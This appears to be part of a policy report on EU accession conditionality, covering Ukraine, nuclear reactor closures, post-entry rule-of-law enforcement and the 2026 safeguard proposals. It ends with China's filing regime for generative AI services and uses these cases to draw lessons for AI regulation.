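| Gradual integration | Candidate | None | Access field by field |

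Ukraine has already gained much this way. In January 2026 it joined the EU's mobile roaming area, which lets people use their phones abroad at domestic rates. It takes part in the Horizon Europe research programme and the Erasmus+ exchange programme. The EU has also committed up to €50 billion for 2024–2027 through the Ukraine Facility, a fund that ties payments to reform benchmarks. Anghel argues that working with EU agencies helps Ukrainian officials learn the rules long before they have to apply all of them.

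The EU granted some of this access for reasons other than compliance with its rules. It gave Ukraine tariff-free and quota-free trade in June 2022 because of the war, then reimposed tariffs and quotas three years later after protests by Polish and other farmers. The EU can withdraw access from a candidate much more easily than from a member, which preserves its leverage. The weakness is that a Ukrainian exporter who had followed every EU rule would still have lost access. Staged access to an AI model would have the same weakness if a regulator could narrow it for reasons unrelated to safety, because the developer would then have less reason to pass the next test.

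Gradual integration may also lead governments to put off the hardest reforms, such as those of the courts, because a government that already has roaming, research money and access to much of the market has less to gain from full membership. But smaller rewards that arrive within a year or two can motivate a government that would heavily discount a distant one. It is too early to know which effect is stronger. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a common framework for bringing candidates into fields such as energy, transport and defence. The New Union Post's *The EU's idea behind the new model of gradual integration* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the approach to be "coherent, strategic and predictable", which suggests that it was not before.

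### When joining first would be better

Admitting a country before it meets the standards would make sense if waiting did more damage than a badly prepared member would, and if membership would prevent that damage. Ministers believed in 1976 that waiting would do more damage in Greece's case, and this is easier to believe about a country at war. But it is doubtful that membership would prevent the damage in Ukraine's case. SWP judges that the EU cannot offer Ukraine adequate security despite the mutual assistance clause in its treaty, and that only individual European states could realistically give guarantees. Merz's proposal included a political commitment to apply that clause to Ukraine as an associate, so even this benefit might not require full membership. The EU has also arranged a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027 without admitting Ukraine.

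The EU would also need a way to withhold further rights from a new member that stopped reforming. If that member could veto budgets or later accessions, it could bargain for its remaining rights instead of earning them, as Papandreou bargained for money in 1984. Reverse enlargement could have avoided this only by keeping such vetoes from Ukraine until the end of the process.

The best argument for joining first is that conditions set before entry may stop encouraging reform. This was nearly true of Ukraine in February 2026, when it could not open a negotiating cluster however many laws it passed, because Hungary was objecting over a single bilateral dispute. A government in that position has little reason to carry out unpopular reforms, and early membership would at least have given it something in return. The argument weakened after April, when a change of government in Budapest made the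 ordinary route to membership usable again.

The EU can also deal with this problem without reversing the order. In its October package, the Commission suggested that member states open clusters and take other intermediate steps by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single country can block. A candidate that met the conditions for a step could then take it despite one neighbour's objection. The final treaty would still need every member state's consent.

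## Soviet-designed reactors: a safety condition without a common safety law

Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria had to commit to closing eight Soviet-designed nuclear reactors before the EU would admit them. The EU demanded this even though it had almost no binding law on how safe a reactor had to be. Its nuclear law, based on the Euratom treaty of 1957, covered matters such as radiation protection and left the safety of reactor design and operation to each member state.

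### Eight reactors and their closing dates

The two reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The four oldest reactors at Kozloduy in Bulgaria and the two at the Bohunice V1 plant in Slovakia were VVER-440/230s, an early Soviet pressurised water design. All eight lacked a massive steel and concrete containment, the final barrier against a large release of radiation, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016). Western regulators also doubted that the weaker structures around the VVERs could withstand a break in one of the large cooling pipes.

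The EU had already tried aid, making about €840 million available for nuclear safety in the East between 1991 and 1998, according to a Commission paper reproduced by CVCE. A Greenpeace campaigner told RFE/RL (2000) that some of the reactors at Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, should have closed in 1997 and 1998 under an earlier agreement, but they were still running. In December 1998 EU leaders agreed in Vienna to use accession "as a lever" for closing the oldest reactors, the British government told the UK Parliament (1999). Within a year Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had all announced closure timetables.

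The EU then pressed for earlier or firmer dates. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Slovakia wanted to run Bohunice V1 until 2012, but the EU refused. Lithuania agreed to close its first reactor before 2005 but wanted to leave the date for the second to an energy strategy due in 2004. It gave way in June 2002, and VOA reported that the issue had been the main obstacle to its membership. Bulgaria planned to close Kozloduy 3 and 4 in 2008 and 2010, but the EU insisted on 2006.

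| Reactor | Agreed closure | Actual shutdown | Share of 30-year design life used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 | Before 2005 | December 2004 | 65% |
| Ignalina 2 | End of 2009 | December 2009 | 73% |
| Bohunice V1, reactor 1 | End of 2006 | December 2006 | 89% |
| Bohunice V1, reactor 2 | End of 2008 | December 2008 | 93% |
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | Before 2003 | December 2002 | 94% and 90% |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 2006 | December 2006 | 86% and 82% |

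The three countries met every deadline. Only Bulgaria, which joined in January 2007, had to shut the reactors before entry. Lithuania and Slovakia joined in May 2004 with all four of the reactors they had agreed to close still running, and Ignalina 2 operated inside the EU for more than five years. Those two countries had promised in the accession treaty to close the reactors by set dates. They kept that promise after the EU could no longer exclude them, although the EU was still paying them for the closures.

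### A demand outside the acquis

The member states wanted to judge the candidates' reactors without giving the EU power over their own. In a January 2002 note, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *Presidency note on monitoring nuclear safety in candidate countries* (2002), the Council's presidency wrote that the usual structure for monitoring the acquis "cannot apply in this case" because enlargement was not to transfer any national powers to the Community. Experts from the member states would review the candidates instead. The Commission treated their recommendations as part of the EU's position on the energy chapter, so they carried weight in the negotiations without being law.

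The standard was vague. In 1998 the ministers had asked candidates for "internationally accepted levels of safety", according to a January 1999 answer to the UK Parliament (1999). By 2001 the phrase was a "high level of nuclear safety". In October 2000 a Council working group was still discussing how to define the standard, according to *How safe is safe enough?*, Lorenz's (2000) paper for Friends of the Earth Europe. The three governments had announced their closures about a year earlier, before the EU had defined the standard that the reactors failed to meet.

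The EU's powers were also in dispute. Euratom had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty, in January 2000. The EU's court was considering the declaration that set out which parts of the treaty fell within Euratom's powers when the Commission published its report *On the implementation of the obligations of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2001).

### Who judged the reactors, and how

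The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) brought together the heads of the nuclear regulators of ten countries, nine of them in the EU. It published a first report on the candidate countries in March 1999 but admitted that in some cases it had lacked the direct information to form an opinion. For its 2000 report, *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries*, WENRA's members gathered more evidence from the candidates' regulators and plant operators and set up a task force on the VVER-440/230s.

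WENRA compared each plant with Western European reactors of the same vintage. It looked at the layers of protection against an accident and at whether the national regulator had enough independence, staff and money. It did not assess any plant's safety in detail, and it declined to compare the plants' estimated accident probabilities because the available studies differed too much in depth and quality.

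The verdicts differed from plant to plant:

- **Ignalina** could not realistically reach the Western level, despite large improvements.
- **Kozloduy 1–4** had not reached an acceptable level. Even if Bulgaria solved the problem of a large pipe break, it would need much more time and work to bring them up to the Western standard.
- **Bohunice V1** should reach the Western level if Slovakia could solve the same problem.

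WENRA found that the sixteen newer Soviet-designed reactors in the candidate countries, such as those at Paks in Hungary and Dukovany in the Czech Republic, had reached the Western safety level or could reach it once their operators finished planned improvements.

The Council's Working Party on Nuclear Safety, made up of experts from all fifteen member states, turned this kind of judgement into demands. In May 2001 it adopted a report with recommendations for every candidate, including those without nuclear power plants. The most urgent recommendations required firm commitments with deadlines. The candidates had to reply in writing by the end of October 2001, and the experts checked the replies from February to May 2002.

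They did this largely from documents, but could send small teams to ask technical questions. They checked whether each country had understood the recommendation, whether its measures seemed adequate, and whether it had the staff and money to finish on time. They did not repeat the national regulator's detailed work. The resulting report, the Council of the European Union's *Peer review status report on nuclear safety in the context of enlargement* (2002), gives a short assessment of each country.

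The reviewers also worried about safety in the years before closure. Ignalina 2 was to get a second, independent shutdown system, which they considered very important to the case for running it until 2009. Installation had already slipped to May 2004, and they feared further delay. They asked Lithuania and Slovakia to keep staff motivated at plants that were due to close. WENRA had seen a similar problem at Kozloduy 1 and 2, where it did not expect Bulgaria to do the relevant safety work because the reactors were about to shut. An AI regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw a model by a fixed date could face the same problem, since the developer would have little reason to keep fixing the model in the meantime.

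### The complaint of a double standard

The working party accepted that its demands on candidates "ought not to be stricter" than those in force in the EU. But without common EU requirements, a candidate had no text it could cite to show that the demands were stricter. Existing members faced much weaker demands, and none had to close a reactor as a result of the Laeken summit in December 2001. Their leaders promised there to maintain a high level of nuclear safety and called for regular reports from national experts, according to the Oireachtas (2002), Ireland's parliament.

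Slovakia had some reason to complain about having to close the Bohunice V1 units. According to an interview with RFE/RL, operators of this reactor type believed that more money had been spent on safety there than at any other units of the type, and WENRA thought the units might yet reach the Western safety level. The Greenpeace campaigner replied that governments in the region were using short-term upgrades, paid for by the West, as an argument for keeping old reactors open.

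Bulgaria objected most strongly, over the closure of Kozloduy 3 and 4. In 2000 WENRA had found that safety work there was at least three years behind the work at Bohunice, with too little money set aside to continue it. Bulgaria argued that it had since upgraded both reactors and that they had passed international reviews, including one by an International Atomic Energy Agency mission in 2002. It saw no technical reason to close them in 2006.

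In its reply, the EU relied mainly on an understanding Bulgaria had signed with the Commission in 1999, in which it agreed to close all four old reactors at the earliest possible dates. The working party reaffirmed this commitment in June 2002. It found that Bulgaria had dealt adequately with most of its recommendations, but it wanted further monitoring of the upgrades to units 3 and 4. Its method also took into account the closure commitments "made by or expected from" the three countries. The experts were therefore assessing how safely the reactors would run until they closed, and a good result could not delay the closure.

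The evidence for closure was strong for Ignalina, where both groups of experts agreed that no realistic upgrade would be enough. It was weaker for Bohunice V1 and Kozloduy 3 and 4. EU documents often call all eight reactors "non-upgradable", but the European Court of Auditors describes an upgrade to Western standards only as uneconomical. Whether an upgrade is worth the money depends on how long the reactor may run afterwards, and the EU had already fixed the closure dates. The EU could still reasonably refuse to reopen one country's deal, because the other two would then have asked for the same.

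### What it cost and who paid

Lithuania gave up the most. Ignalina 2 alone met about 70% of the country's electricity demand, and the plant's workforce fell from 4,500 in 2003 to about 1,500 in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025). Kozloduy supplied 47% of Bulgaria's electricity in 1999, according to PNNL's *Status Report 2001* (2001), but its two largest reactors stayed open.

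In a protocol to Lithuania's accession treaty, the EU recognised that decommissioning Ignalina was too great a burden for a country of its size and promised "adequate" help. Lithuania could also use the treaty's safeguard clause until the end of 2012 if the closure disrupted its energy supply, according to EU Monitor. At the time, both sides considered some €500 million in aid a good deal for Lithuania, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes nuclear no*. By the end of 2027 the EU will have given Lithuania €2.2 billion, €1.9 billion of it for decommissioning and the rest for measures such as securing its energy supply.

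The European Court of Auditors examined the programmes in 2011 and again in 2016. It expected EU support for the three countries to reach €3.8 billion by 2020. The estimated cost of decommissioning had risen from €4.1 billion to €5.7 billion in five years, and would double if it included the final disposal of spent fuel. A storage facility for spent fuel at Ignalina was ten years late, which delayed the removal of fuel from the reactors and added more than €60 million in maintenance costs.

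The auditors concluded that the EU's funding had "not created the right incentives for timely and cost-effective decommissioning". No rule required the three countries to contribute a fixed share, and Lithuania's national funds covered less than 8% of its costs. Lithuanian officials took the protocol to mean the EU would keep paying for cost increases. The auditors cited the principle that the polluter should pay, and recommended ending the special programmes after 2020 unless there was a clear need to continue them.

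The EU continued them but capped its share for 2021–2027, at 50% for Kozloduy and Bohunice and 86% for Ignalina. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) gives the funding since the programmes began:

| Plant | Total budget | Paid or committed by the EU | National share | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina | €3.35 billion | 60.5% | 14.0% | 2038 |
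| Kozloduy 1–4 | €1.36 billion | 63.7% | 35.7% | 2030 |
| Bohunice V1 | €1.22 billion | 58.8% | 40.5% | 2027 |

About a quarter of Ignalina's budget still had no funding, and the Commission considered the risk of delay very high at all three plants. Lithuania has since been revising its plan, and the work should now end in 2049, twenty years later than Lithuania expected in 2011. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme* (2025) would provide another €678 million for 2028–2034.

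The Commission also considered stopping the aid in 2027. It found that Lithuania's economy could generally bear the cost, but warned that the EU would lose its influence over the remaining safety work and could seriously damage its reputation in a country that had closed the plant at its request. Lithuania has not needed the EU's consent to membership since it joined in 2004, but the EU now needs it to finish the work and has promised by treaty to help pay.

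### Binding law came afterwards

In 1999, EU leaders meeting in Cologne stressed the urgent need for high European nuclear safety standards (European Parliament, 2002). The first binding EU law on the safety of nuclear installations, Directive 2009/71/Euratom, followed ten years later. It requires every member state to have a national safety framework and an independent regulator. Member states had until July 2011 to write it into national law, and by then all eight reactors had shut down. The EU later made compliance with the directive a condition for new decommissioning money, so the three countries eventually had to meet a written standard in return for aid.

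The closures show that a gatekeeper can impose a safety condition before it has a settled body of rules. The EU could do so because the candidates badly wanted to join, experienced regulators could compare their reactors with similar ones in the West, and the EU was willing to pay much of the cost. It also helped that the final demand was clear, in the terms of the external incentives model. The standard behind it, "a high level of nuclear safety", was open to argument, but anyone could check whether a reactor had stopped producing electricity by 31 December.

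A government without detailed AI standards could likewise make a narrow demand, such as forbidding a developer to publish the weights of a particular model. It would be harder to require that the model be "safe", and harder still to find reviewers with comparable experience.

The vague standard mattered most to a country that tried to improve its reactors. If the EU had set written requirements in 1999, Bulgaria could have upgraded Kozloduy 3 and 4 to meet them and asked to keep the reactors open. Instead, no upgrade could change the closing date, and Bulgarians had good reason to suspect that it had been decided by politics. An AI regulator that wanted a developer to make a banned model safer would have to say in advance what result would lift the ban.

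## Bulgaria, Romania and Hungary: breaking the rules after entry

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU on 1 January 2007 with unfinished court reforms and a poor record of prosecuting corruption. Hungary had met the political criterion when it joined in 2004, but six years later a new government began to weaken its courts and press. Since the EU could no longer refuse these countries entry, it monitored Bulgaria and Romania, and later fined Hungary and froze much of its EU funding. In October 2026 the Commission proposed writing stronger penalties into the accession treaties of future members.

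### Monitoring after entry

The EU knew about the problems in Bulgaria and Romania before it admitted them. Gateva's *Post-Accession Conditionality* (2010) uses more than 80 interviews in Brussels to study how the EU treated the two countries before and after entry. In May 2006 the Commission listed 16 areas of serious concern in Bulgaria and 14 in Romania. By September it had cut the lists to six and four. The EU could have postponed entry by a year under the accession treaty, a power it did not have over the countries that joined in 2004, but it admitted both countries on time.

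The Commission turned the remaining concerns into benchmarks that the two countries had to meet as members, under an arrangement called the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). Bulgaria's benchmarks included amending its constitution to secure the independence of its judges, investigating corruption among senior officials and carrying out a strategy against organised crime. Romania's four benchmarks included setting up an agency to check officials' assets and conflicts of interest. The Commission had to report on progress at least every six months.

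The treaty also contained safeguard clauses, which the Commission could use for up to three years after entry. The clause on justice and home affairs allowed the Commission to release other member states from their duty to recognise a country's judgments and arrest warrants if that country's courts remained too weak. The Commission never used any of the clauses, and they expired at the start of 2010, when both countries still fell short of their benchmarks.

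### Why the threats failed

Gateva compares the conditions, monitoring and incentives in the EU's policy before and after entry. The conditions became more specific after entry and the monitoring reports more frequent, so she concludes that neither can explain why reform stayed slow, which leaves the incentives as the remaining explanation.

Before entry, the EU rewarded a candidate at each step, for example by opening talks or closing a negotiating chapter, and could punish it by delaying the next step. After entry, money was the only reward left, and the EU had already allocated most of it.

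The threats were weak too. Refusing to recognise Bulgarian arrest warrants would have made it harder to catch criminals without improving Bulgaria's courts. One EU official told Gateva that the justice safeguard was "a Mickey Mouse clause". Using it would also have meant admitting that the EU had let the two countries in too early, at a time when public support for further enlargement was falling. In July 2008, in its most critical report on Bulgaria, the Commission said it considered support more effective than sanctions. The Dutch minister for EU affairs asked it to consider the justice safeguard in May 2009, and it again declined.

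Gateva may be too quick to conclude that the conditions themselves were not at fault. One of Romania's benchmarks was to "continue to conduct professional, non-partisan investigations" into high-level corruption, a task with no obvious end. The Commission added lists of tasks in 2009 and ten recommendations in 2010. It also planned to lift the benchmarks all at once, so a government that met one gained nothing until it had met the rest. In terms of the external incentives model, the conditions were unclear as well as poorly rewarded.

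The Commission had more success withholding money, which it did under its ordinary financial rules. In 2008 it suspended over €500 million for Bulgaria after finding irregularities and suspected fraud, and in November Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of this. The Commission also suspended €142 million in farm payments to Romania. An official involved in the monitoring said that "it is only pressure and punishment that works" and that the cuts had strongly motivated the Bulgarian government.

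In its 2010 report, the Commission praised "a strong reform momentum" in Bulgaria. But it said this momentum began in July 2009, when Bulgarians elected a new government, so the cuts may not be the only cause.

### What the monitoring achieved

Bulgaria and Romania passed EU laws on time despite their weak courts, and in 2008 Bulgaria became the first member with no single-market directives overdue. The benchmarks addressed the harder question of whether judges and prosecutors would act against powerful people.

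Romania made more progress against corruption than Bulgaria. It set up the integrity agency that the Commission had asked for, and its anti-corruption prosecutors, whose office predated accession, brought cases against ministers and members of parliament. The courts jailed a former prime minister, Adrian Năstase, in 2012. The Commission's regular reports gave Romanian reformers an outside authority to cite, and Brussels criticised every attempt to weaken the prosecutors. An official who helped to run the mechanism, and so was not a neutral judge, told Gateva that without it "the situation would be much worse".

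Romania's progress did not last. In January 2017 the Commission thought the country was close to meeting its benchmarks, but within days a new government issued a decree that decriminalised some abuses of office. It withdrew the decree only after the largest street protests since the fall of communism. The following year the government dismissed the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, and the Commission concluded that Romania had gone backwards and gave it extra recommendations. In 2021, fourteen years after Romania joined, the EU's court ruled that the benchmarks were legally binding on it, which gave Romanian judges grounds to set aside national rules that conflicted with them.

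Bulgaria amended its constitution in 2015 to reorganise the body that appoints judges, but its courts convicted few senior officials. The Commission judged in 2019 that Bulgaria had done enough. The next summer, Bulgarians began months of protests against corruption and the chief prosecutor.

Other member states could meanwhile reward reform in Bulgaria and Romania with entry to the Schengen area, which the Commission could not grant. In 2009 the Commission discussed making the end of its monitoring a condition for joining Schengen, but dropped the idea. The Netherlands made the link anyway and blocked both countries in 2011, citing the Commission's reports. This gave the two governments an incentive to reform, until Austria blocked them in 2022 over irregular migration, which had nothing to do with their courts.

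The Commission formally closed the mechanism in September 2023, after more than sixteen years. It now covers Bulgaria and Romania in its yearly rule-of-law reports on every member state. Both countries became full members of Schengen in January 2025.

The EU demanded more work on courts and corruption from Croatia before it joined in 2013, and did not impose similar monitoring afterwards. It still makes such demands of candidates through the "fundamentals" cluster. This helps prevent countries from joining with unfinished reforms, but does less to stop a country from completing its reforms and later reversing them.

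### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution without opposition votes. The new constitution took effect in 2012. Parliament narrowed the constitutional court's powers and filled it with judges chosen by the governing party. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior ones at once.

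Hungary's government put the media under a regulator whose members Fidesz had chosen. In 2018 owners close to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review.

EU law gave the Commission few grounds to object, because it contains little about how a country should organise its courts or media. The Commission therefore challenged Hungary's retirement rule for judges as age discrimination and won in November 2012. Hungary changed the law, but by then new judges held many of the vacant posts, so the political takeover stayed largely in place.

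Most of the acquis consists of detailed rules, which the Commission and the court continue to enforce after entry. The political criterion has no comparable text, so the entry check was least exact on the matters it covers, and enforcement afterwards was also weakest there. This helps to explain why Hungary's record differs from the generally good compliance of the 2004 entrants.

### Article 7 and the need for unanimity

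The EU's heaviest sanction is in Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. The member states introduced it in a treaty signed in 1997, when they were preparing to admit the post-communist countries. It has several steps:

1. The Council can find, by a four-fifths majority and with the European Parliament's consent, that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of the Union's values. This works as a formal warning.
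2. The leaders of the other member states can find, unanimously and again with the Parliament's consent, that a serious and persistent breach exists.
3. The Council can then suspend some of the country's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority. The country must still meet its obligations.

The European Parliament asked the Council to take the first step against Hungary in September 2018. Over the next seven years, the Council held hearings but never voted. Other governments would have blocked the second step anyway. The Commission had begun the same procedure against Poland in December 2017 over changes to its courts, and the two governments promised to veto sanctions against each other. After Poland changed government in late 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, promised to protect Hungary.

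One committed ally makes unanimity impossible, but it would be hard to reach even without such alliances. Suppose each of the 26 other governments had an independent 95% chance of supporting a sanction. The chance that all 26 would agree is 0.95 to the power of 26, or about 26%. If the rule required only 72% of them, or 19 governments, approval would be almost certain. Real governments influence each other, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a unanimity rule reduces the odds.

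### Court fines and frozen money

The EU's court can fine a member state without the consent of other governments. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for every day it continued to ignore a 2020 ruling on the treatment of asylum seekers. By comparison, Greece's fine over the rubbish dump on Crete had been €20,000 a day. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. By the end of 2025 the daily fines had passed €500 million, and Hungary still had not complied. Orbán's government had made opposition to migration central to its appeal, so obeying the ruling might have done it more political damage than the fine did.

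The EU withheld much larger sums under other rules. The conditionality regulation, in force since January 2021, allows the Council to suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law damage the EU's budget or seriously risk doing so. The Council decides by qualified majority, so a government's single ally cannot block a suspension. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022. Because the regulation protects the budget, and democracy only indirectly, it covers rigged public contracts but generally not a takeover of newspapers.

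The Commission opened the first case under the regulation in April 2022, against Hungary. That December the Council suspended about €6.3 billion, or 55% of the funding for three regional development programmes. The Commission had proposed 65%, about €7.5 billion, but the governments gave Hungary credit for some reforms. In the same round of bargaining, Hungary lifted its vetoes on an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and on a global minimum tax for companies.

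The Commission restricted more money under separate rules. It held back most of Hungary's roughly €22 billion in regional funding until the country met conditions on fundamental rights. It also tied €10.4 billion from the pandemic recovery fund to 27 reforms, most of them concerning corruption and the courts.

Hungary did change some laws in response. It created an authority to watch for corruption in EU-funded projects, and in 2023 it gave more power to a council of judges that is independent of the government. In December 2023 the Commission accepted the court reform and released about €10 billion. The next day Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open accession talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament suspected that the Commission had released the money in exchange for Orbán's cooperation, and sued the Commission over the release.

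Hungary's government continued to restrict its critics in ways that the conditions did not cover. In the same month that the EU released some of the funds, parliament created an office to investigate organisations that receive foreign money, including newspapers and campaign groups. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion of the suspended money when it expired at the end of 2024, and still could not access about €18 billion in 2025.

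Freezing the money thus led Hungary to change particular laws where the EU had made a precise demand, but it did not reverse the government's general direction. Voters did that in April 2026 by voting Orbán out. His opponent, Péter Magyar, had promised to bring the EU funds home, so the sanctions gave the opposition a campaign issue. Hungary also had a weak economy and a series of corruption scandals, so it is hard to tell how much the frozen money affected the result.

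### The safeguards proposed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission published "Preparing for a wider Union", a plan for adapting the EU to new members. It proposed that future accession treaties contain an "institutional safeguard" against serious backsliding. Other member states could suspend a newcomer's vote if it stopped respecting the EU's values during its first 15 years of membership, according to Reuters' *EU Commission floats safeguards against democratic backsliding by new members* (2026). They could also freeze its EU funds. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission also wanted more time to use the older kind of safeguard clause, in fields such as the internal market and justice. Bulgaria's and Romania's clauses had expired after three years.

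Stronger safeguard clauses were already part of the staged accession model, a 2023 plan for admitting countries step by step, according to CEP. In June 2026 Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France and Germany circulated a paper with similar proposals, including a binding "non-regression clause" that would prohibit a new member from going backwards on EU values, according to Agence Europe's *Benelux, France and Germany propose limiting voting rights of new countries*. They also wanted candidates to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, before becoming members. *Challenge accepted* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, agreed that strong rule-of-law safeguards were necessary but found little of the spirit of European integration in the five countries' paper.

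The October plan was not legally binding, according to The New Union Post's *What is (and is not) in the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026). The safeguards would take effect only through an accession treaty. At the end of the month the Commission issued an informal paper with draft legal texts for the safeguards, according to The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). The grounds for using them would include serious breaches of the EU's basic values and of "sincere cooperation", members' duty to help each other carry out the treaties. A country could thus lose its vote for persistently obstructing the Union as well as for undermining its own courts.

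Montenegro is the closest to membership, so its treaty will come first. Governments began discussing the clauses in late October and were divided over the 15-year period and the suspension of votes, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro* (2026). In November Ireland, which held the Council presidency, suggested ten years, extendable by five. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reports that governments also disagreed about how to trigger the measures.

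By 7 December they were close to a deal that kept the power to suspend votes, according to Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026). Ireland had proposed that a suspension should require a "reinforced qualified majority", according to *EU blizu usvajanja novih pravila za pristup članica* (2026), a Serbian summary of the same reporting. In EU law this usually means 72% of the voting member states, representing 65% of their population. Once Montenegro joins, the EU will have 28 members if no other country enters or leaves first, and the rules would compare as follows:

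| Decision against Montenegro | Majority required | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7: clear risk of a serious breach | Four-fifths of the other members | 22 of 27 |
| Article 7: serious and persistent breach | Unanimity among the other members, not counting abstentions | 27 of 27 |
| Article 7: suspension of rights after that finding | 72% of the other members, with 65% of their population | 20 of 27 |
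| Conditionality regulation: suspension of payments | 55% of all members, with 65% of the population | 16 of 28 |
| Irish proposal: suspension of votes | Reinforced qualified majority | 20 of 27, on the usual definition |

On that definition, the Irish proposal would keep the majority that Article 7 requires for its last step but drop the unanimous finding that must come first. A single ally could no longer protect a government, the way Poland and Slovakia protected Hungary. Blocking a decision would take eight allies, or a smaller group with more than 35% of the voting members' population, such as Germany, France and Italy.

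### Whether the clauses make members unequal

Candidates fear that the safeguards would make them second-class members, according to Euronews' *EU hopefuls fear new safeguard plans could create second-class members* (2026). Oslobođenje's *EU uvodi strožije mehanizme zaštite, Crna Gora prva će ih osjetiti* (2026) reports that Montenegro will not be able to negotiate over the safeguards. Jovana Marović's policy brief for BiEPAG, *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), accepts that existing members need a credible assurance that reforms will last but warns against a prolonged second tier of membership.

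Some existing members share the concern. Italy, Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia circulated their own paper in the summer (European Western Balkans, 2026). They rejected anything that could make membership seem second-class, and argued that new requirements would discourage candidates and so weaken the EU's influence over them.

The legal scholar Spieker (2026), in *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, calls the proposed clauses an Article 7 procedure for late arrivals "at a discount", with a much broader scope and much lower thresholds. One of his two objections is that an accession treaty may make only those "adjustments" to the EU treaties that a new member's entry requires, and he doubts that a new power to suspend voting rights qualifies. An earlier article in Verfassungsblog (2024) made a similar objection to a proposal by the think tank Bruegel to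 use Ukraine's accession to introduce new sanctions for existing members too. It argued that such a procedure would clash with Article 7.

Spieker also objects that the clauses violate the equality of member states and the underlying equality of EU citizens. If the governments of Hungary and Montenegro both took control of their courts in 2035, one friendly government could help Hungary keep its vote, but a majority could take away Montenegro's. Montenegrins would then have to obey new EU laws on which their government had no vote, while Hungarians living under the same abuses would still be represented.

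Díez Sánchez (2026), in *Wider Always Meant Unequal*, replies that the clauses would not create a fundamentally new legal situation, because enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between old and new members. Some of these remain today, and the EU's court has approved them. CEPS (2023) had made a related argument for the staged accession model, which would temporarily limit new members' voting rights. It said that equality is a constitutional principle but not an absolute one, and that the limits are a suitable and necessary way to keep the institutions working.

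The precedents support Díez Sánchez only in part. Germany's seven-year limit on Polish workers was also unequal treatment, but it did not affect Poland's vote on EU law. However, it applied to Poles no matter how well their government behaved, whereas the new safeguard would never affect a country that respected the EU's values. Applying the same rule to all members would be fairer, but it would require changing Article 7, and any government that expected to be a target could refuse to ratify the change.

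The EU has in effect accepted that a check at entry does not ensure that a country keeps following the rules, at least where detailed law and regular enforcement do not continue afterwards. The proposed safeguard still has an end date. Orbán's government began its changes six years after Hungary joined, so either version of the safeguard would have covered them at first. Poland's government began to take control of its constitutional court in late 2015, more than eleven years after entry, when a ten-year safeguard would have expired unless the other members had extended it.

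A fixed probation period would work even less well for AI developers, because a company's newest model may be its most dangerous even if the company has followed the rules for years.

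## China: passing a national standard before a chatbot is launched

China already requires companies to meet a written safety standard before they launch a chatbot, which makes it the nearest working example of a pre-release requirement for AI. A company that wants to offer the mainland public a generative AI service, which produces text, images or other content, must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company tests its model against the standard and lets officials try it. The CAC had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026.

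### Which services have to file

The rule comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model, run it internally or offer it abroad without filing.

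Article 17 requires filing only from public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and the measures define neither phrase. An April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment of every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower wording seems to have exempted few companies. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that in practice the rule covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users.

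The final measures also dropped the draft's explicit requirement for an assessment before launch. Article 17 refers instead to the filing procedure in a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets companies file up to ten working days after launch. Regulators made AI companies wait for approval anyway. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. One said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later". "Conformity first" in EU accession developed similarly, after EU leaders had agreed a looser text in 1993.

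### From self-assessment to the register

The lawyers' accounts differ in places, but the usual route looks like this:

1. The company files its algorithm on the CAC's website. This is largely a formality.
2. It tests its model against the standard, or hires an outside agency to do so. It submits a report on the results with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
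3. It gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for trying out the model. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
4. The application goes to the national CAC. Some lawyers said that the provincial offices test models themselves, others that they only forward the documents.
5. Once satisfied, the CAC gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list.

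Approval typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. A company whose app sends requests to someone else's filed model can use a shorter procedure called registration, which local offices handle.

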